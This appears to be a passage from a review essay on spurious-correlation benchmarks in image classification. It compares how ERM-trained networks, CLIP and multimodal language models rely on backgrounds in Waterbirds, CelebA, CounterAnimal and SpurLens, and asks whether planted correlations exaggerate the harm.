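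This difference may explain an odd result in the study by Bell and colleagues. Under ERM, accuracy varies far more between groups in coloured MNIST than in Waterbirds, yet K, their measure of the difficulty that the cue adds, is lower for coloured MNIST. K compares ERM with a reweighted network, and random labels limit any network's accuracy. If the benchmark's copy of coloured MNIST kept the original settings, a network that read every digit correctly would match only 75% of the labels. The best method's worst-group accuracy of 71.1% is consistent with that limit.

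### Making the bird or the background easier to use

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that the other experiments mix: a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They measure bias against a statistically optimal classifier, so a network counts as biased only if it uses a feature more than the feature's predictivity justifies.

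In one result they analyse a simplified network with a single hidden layer and two features. Each feature i has an availability a(i), which is a scaling factor on its signal, and a predictivity expressed as μ(i), the distance between the class average and the decision boundary in standard deviations. For a network with the common ReLU activation function, the prediction is more sensitive to the cue than to the core feature when

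a(cue) × μ(cue) > a(core) × μ(core).

A feature that is right 95% of the time has a μ of 1.64, and one that is right 99% of the time has a μ of 2.33. By this formula, a 95% background outweighs a 99% bird once it is about 1.4 times as available. The condition has the same form as the inequality for the toy model of simplicity bias, which also multiplies a cue's strength by a measure of its reliability. The toy model was linear, but Hermann and colleagues prove that a linear network has no such bias by their measure. The two analyses define the preference for a feature differently.

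They then ran two sets of experiments on Waterbirds, both with the predictivity of the bird fixed at 99%. In the first, they generated a version of the dataset without any correlation, drew training sets of 1,200 images from it, and trained ResNet-18 networks on them, varying how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images with matching backgrounds and fell steeply on those with mismatched backgrounds. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less, so the background must be more available than the bird.

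In the second set, they altered the images to find out why. They enlarged the bird, blanked out up to eight of nine background squares, turned the background grey, blurred it, and added two kinds of noise to it, with at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. Almost every change that made the background less visible or less informative made the networks rely more on the bird. Heat maps were consistent with this. Networks trained on images with birds at 40% of full size attended mainly to the background, while those trained with birds at 80% attended to the bird.

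How much the spurious background harms a model on Waterbirds depends on choices unrelated to the 95% correlation, such as the size of the pasted bird. With larger birds, ERM would presumably have had a higher worst-group accuracy, and the dispute about simplicity bias would have had a milder standard example. The pattern also held for a fixed ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with only a new output layer trained, though pretraining reduced the reliance on the background.

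Their CelebA experiment used other labels, with "Attractive" as the core feature and "Smiling" as the cue. Smiling affected the model's predictions more than it would affect an optimal classifier's, but this is weak evidence about blond hair. Attractiveness is one of the most subjective labels in the dataset, so it is a poor choice of core feature.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how simple the cue itself is on any of the three datasets. Roder and Schweighofer name simplicity bias as one reason for background reliance, but they measure the resulting loss of accuracy rather than simplicity. Hermann and colleagues' manipulations are still the most direct evidence that ease of extraction matters on Waterbirds.

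### Models that never trained on Waterbirds

Vision-language models learn from very large collections of images and text, and researchers can test them on Waterbirds without further training (zero-shot). For CLIP, they write a caption for each class, and the model's prediction is the caption it scores as the best match for the picture. They can ask multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, which class the bird belongs to.

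The table combines three evaluations with the ERM results of Liu and colleagues. The first two rows come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023). This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who built SubpopBench. The third row comes from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), and the next three come from *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025).

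| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 59.0% | 44.9% | 93.4% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 55.6% | 34.0% | 90.2% | 99.3% |
| CLIP, separate evaluation | 88.3% | 70.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |
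| ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with ERM | 96.3% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 99.3% |

Every model does better on both kinds of bird when the background matches. For waterbirds, the gap is 24 points for the network trained on the skewed data and 13 to 46 points for the others. The others did not learn the pairing of bird and background from Waterbirds, so they presumably picked it up from ordinary pictures, in which ducks tend to be on water.

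The worst-group scores are harder to compare because they also depend on how the question is worded. LLaVA rarely answers that there is a waterbird, so it scores high on landbirds and very low on waterbirds in forests. Llama tends to do the opposite. Roder and Schweighofer found a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a newer multimodal model that they told to ignore the background. They found 31.5% for CLIP and 38.0% for SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever object a text prompt names. But CLIP and SAM 3 classified only 60.0% and 64.1% of all test images correctly, while always answering "landbird" would get 78%. Models this inaccurate can score badly on the worst group for reasons other than the background.

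Some errors also come from the dataset. Hosseini and colleagues gave the models the official list of seventeen kinds of waterbird and asked, "Is there a waterbird in the image?" When a landbird is pasted onto one of the water photographs that contain a stray duck or gull, "yes" is correct but is scored as an error because the image is labeled as a landbird. This could partly explain the low scores on landbirds over water.

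Yang, Nushi and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the Waterbirds training set, changing only the layers that connect its image and text representations. With CLIP's own training loss, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.0% to 89.7% for the large transformer and from 44.9% to 77.1% for the ResNet-50. With ERM it rose less, to 58.1% and 54.4%. Any improvement is surprising, because the training data contains the 95% correlation. The models may have learned from the labels which birds the benchmark counts as waterbirds. It also helped that the team stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set was highest.

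Hosseini and colleagues interpret the gaps in their table as a clear sign that the models rely on spurious cues, but they doubt that the scores are informative about real use. The models may err because pasted pictures look unlike anything they trained on, and Waterbirds was designed for networks that learn the correlation during training. The unfamiliar look of pasted pictures is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores. It explains the gaps less well, because every test image is pasted, whatever its background. But a duck floating among bamboo looks stranger than a duck on a lake, so pasting may not make all the images equally odd.

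On CelebA, the failure on blond men seems to disappear. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether the person has blond hair, its answer matched the label for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women. Yang, Nushi and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy for blond men with CLIP, and left CelebA out of their paper for that reason. But Qwen2-VL also called 18% of the dark-haired men and 25% of the dark-haired women blond, so its worst group is now the dark-haired women, at 74.8%. If the groups have the same proportions as in the training set, only about one in ten of the men it calls blond is labelled blond. Qwen2-VL evidently applies "blond" more broadly than the annotators did. Hosseini and colleagues add that people can't tell the hair colour in many of the cases where the model's answer differs from the label.

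None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, and there seem to be no published Waterbirds scores for those.

### Photographs that nobody edited

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, an attempt to repeat the Waterbirds test on unedited photographs. The dataset has a "common" set of animals in their usual surroundings and a "counter" set of the same kinds of animal in unusual ones. The drop in accuracy from the common set to the counter set is meant to show how much a model relies on the background.

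Every CLIP model in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) shows a drop of more than 5 points. The paper also tests a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings before classifying it, but for some models the drop barely changed, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. The background can't be the whole explanation for the drop in these models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. For example, an animal in an unusual place may also be further from the camera or partly turned away. The paper introduces a synthetic benchmark, COVAR, that varies these factors for each kind of object.

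Natural data in general has this weakness, because nobody can change the place while keeping the animal the same, as Sagawa and colleagues could with their cut-out birds.

SpurLens automatically looks for cues in natural photographs. For each kind of object, such as a fire hydrant, a language model proposes up to 32 things that often appear with it. An object detector then ranks photographs of hydrants by how clearly each of these things is present. The method tests whether a multimodal model recognizes a hydrant in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and keeps the cue with the largest gap in accuracy. Llama recognized 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. Cues also led models to report objects that weren't there. On COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, Qwen2-VL did this in 13.5% of pictures with a strong cue and 1.8%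 without one.

The accuracy gaps look large partly because each was chosen as the largest of many noisy differences. Hosseini and colleagues estimated this inflation by ranking the photographs at random sixteen times, taking the largest gap, and averaging that maximum over repetitions.

| Model | COCO, SpurLens gap | COCO, random rankings | ImageNet classes, SpurLens gap | ImageNet classes, random rankings |
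|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 |

The random gaps are about as large as sampling error predicts. With 100 photographs at each end and an accuracy near 87%, the difference has a standard error of 4.8 points, and the expected maximum of sixteen such differences is 1.77 times that, or 8.4 points. Subtracting the random gap is a rough correction, but it leaves gaps of 2 to 10 points, less than the 13 points or more on Waterbirds. As with CounterAnimal, the remaining gaps may also partly come from some photographs being harder to classify, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or less clearly visible.

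A few cues in natural data are much stronger than the averages suggest. Yang, Nushi and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 version of CLIP recognized only 30.8% of baby pacifiers in ImageNet's validation photographs when no baby was in the picture, 69 percentage points fewer than with a baby. Each ImageNet class has just 50 of these photographs, so the figures are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be chance. Ordinary ERM training on photographs of pacifiers and water bottles, the class CLIP most often confused with pacifiers, was enough to raise the accuracy without a baby to 96.2%.

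*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on ImageNet photographs ranked by how strongly they show a class's usual cues. The gap in accuracy between photographs with strong and weak cues varies greatly between classes. These class gaps are similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69, so a class that one model recognizes mainly in its usual surroundings is likely to be hard for other models to recognize elsewhere.

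### Does planting the correlation exaggerate the harm?

The comparison with natural photographs supports the view that Waterbirds exaggerates the harm from spurious cues. The gaps in natural photographs are smaller after accounting for the random rankings, and part of what remains may come from difficulty rather than from cues. Models have completely ignored a complex feature only when an experimenter made the simple feature trivially easy and, in most cases, perfectly reliable. Waterbirds falls between natural photographs and fully planted cues. Sagawa and colleagues chose its strong correlation, used very distinct scenes as backgrounds, and could have made the birds a different size. Hermann and colleagues' results imply that other reasonable choices would have produced much less harm.

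Broad pretraining also appears to help. In *From What to How* (2025), CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling images of a class from distractors that merely contain its usual cues, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. But CLIP was much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing inside the picture, so the gain is specific to visual cues.

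The same pretraining could be a reason to think the benchmarks understate the harm. Nearly all the networks in these comparisons had already learned to recognize birds from ImageNet, and Hermann and colleagues found that such knowledge reduces reliance on the background. A network for skin lesions or factory parts gets less help from pretraining, which may never have taught it to discount its cue. The benefit may also be lost when a pretrained model is adapted. *Spuriosity Rankings* measures how far a model's accuracy on photographs without the usual cues exceeds what its accuracy on photographs with them would predict. CLIP's advantage on this measure fell significantly after researchers fitted a new output layer to ImageNet.

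The balanced validation images also matter, because researchers use them to choose settings and sometimes to refit the last layer. A practitioner whose data contain no exceptions faces the same situation as in Roder and Schweighofer's second experiment, where ERM's worst-group accuracy is 33.4%. Natural cues are also hard to guess beforehand. In earlier work, human reviewers found none for nearly two thirds of ImageNet's classes.

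The evidence for exaggeration seems stronger for the average case, and the evidence for understatement seems stronger for particular classes and specialized data. Waterbirds allows a fairly direct test of the role of pretraining, since its release includes the script that generates the dataset. Researchers could paste the same birds onto many more backgrounds, train one network from scratch and another from ImageNet weights, and match the two on accuracy when bird and background are unrelated. Any remaining difference on the minority groups would then come mostly from pretraining.
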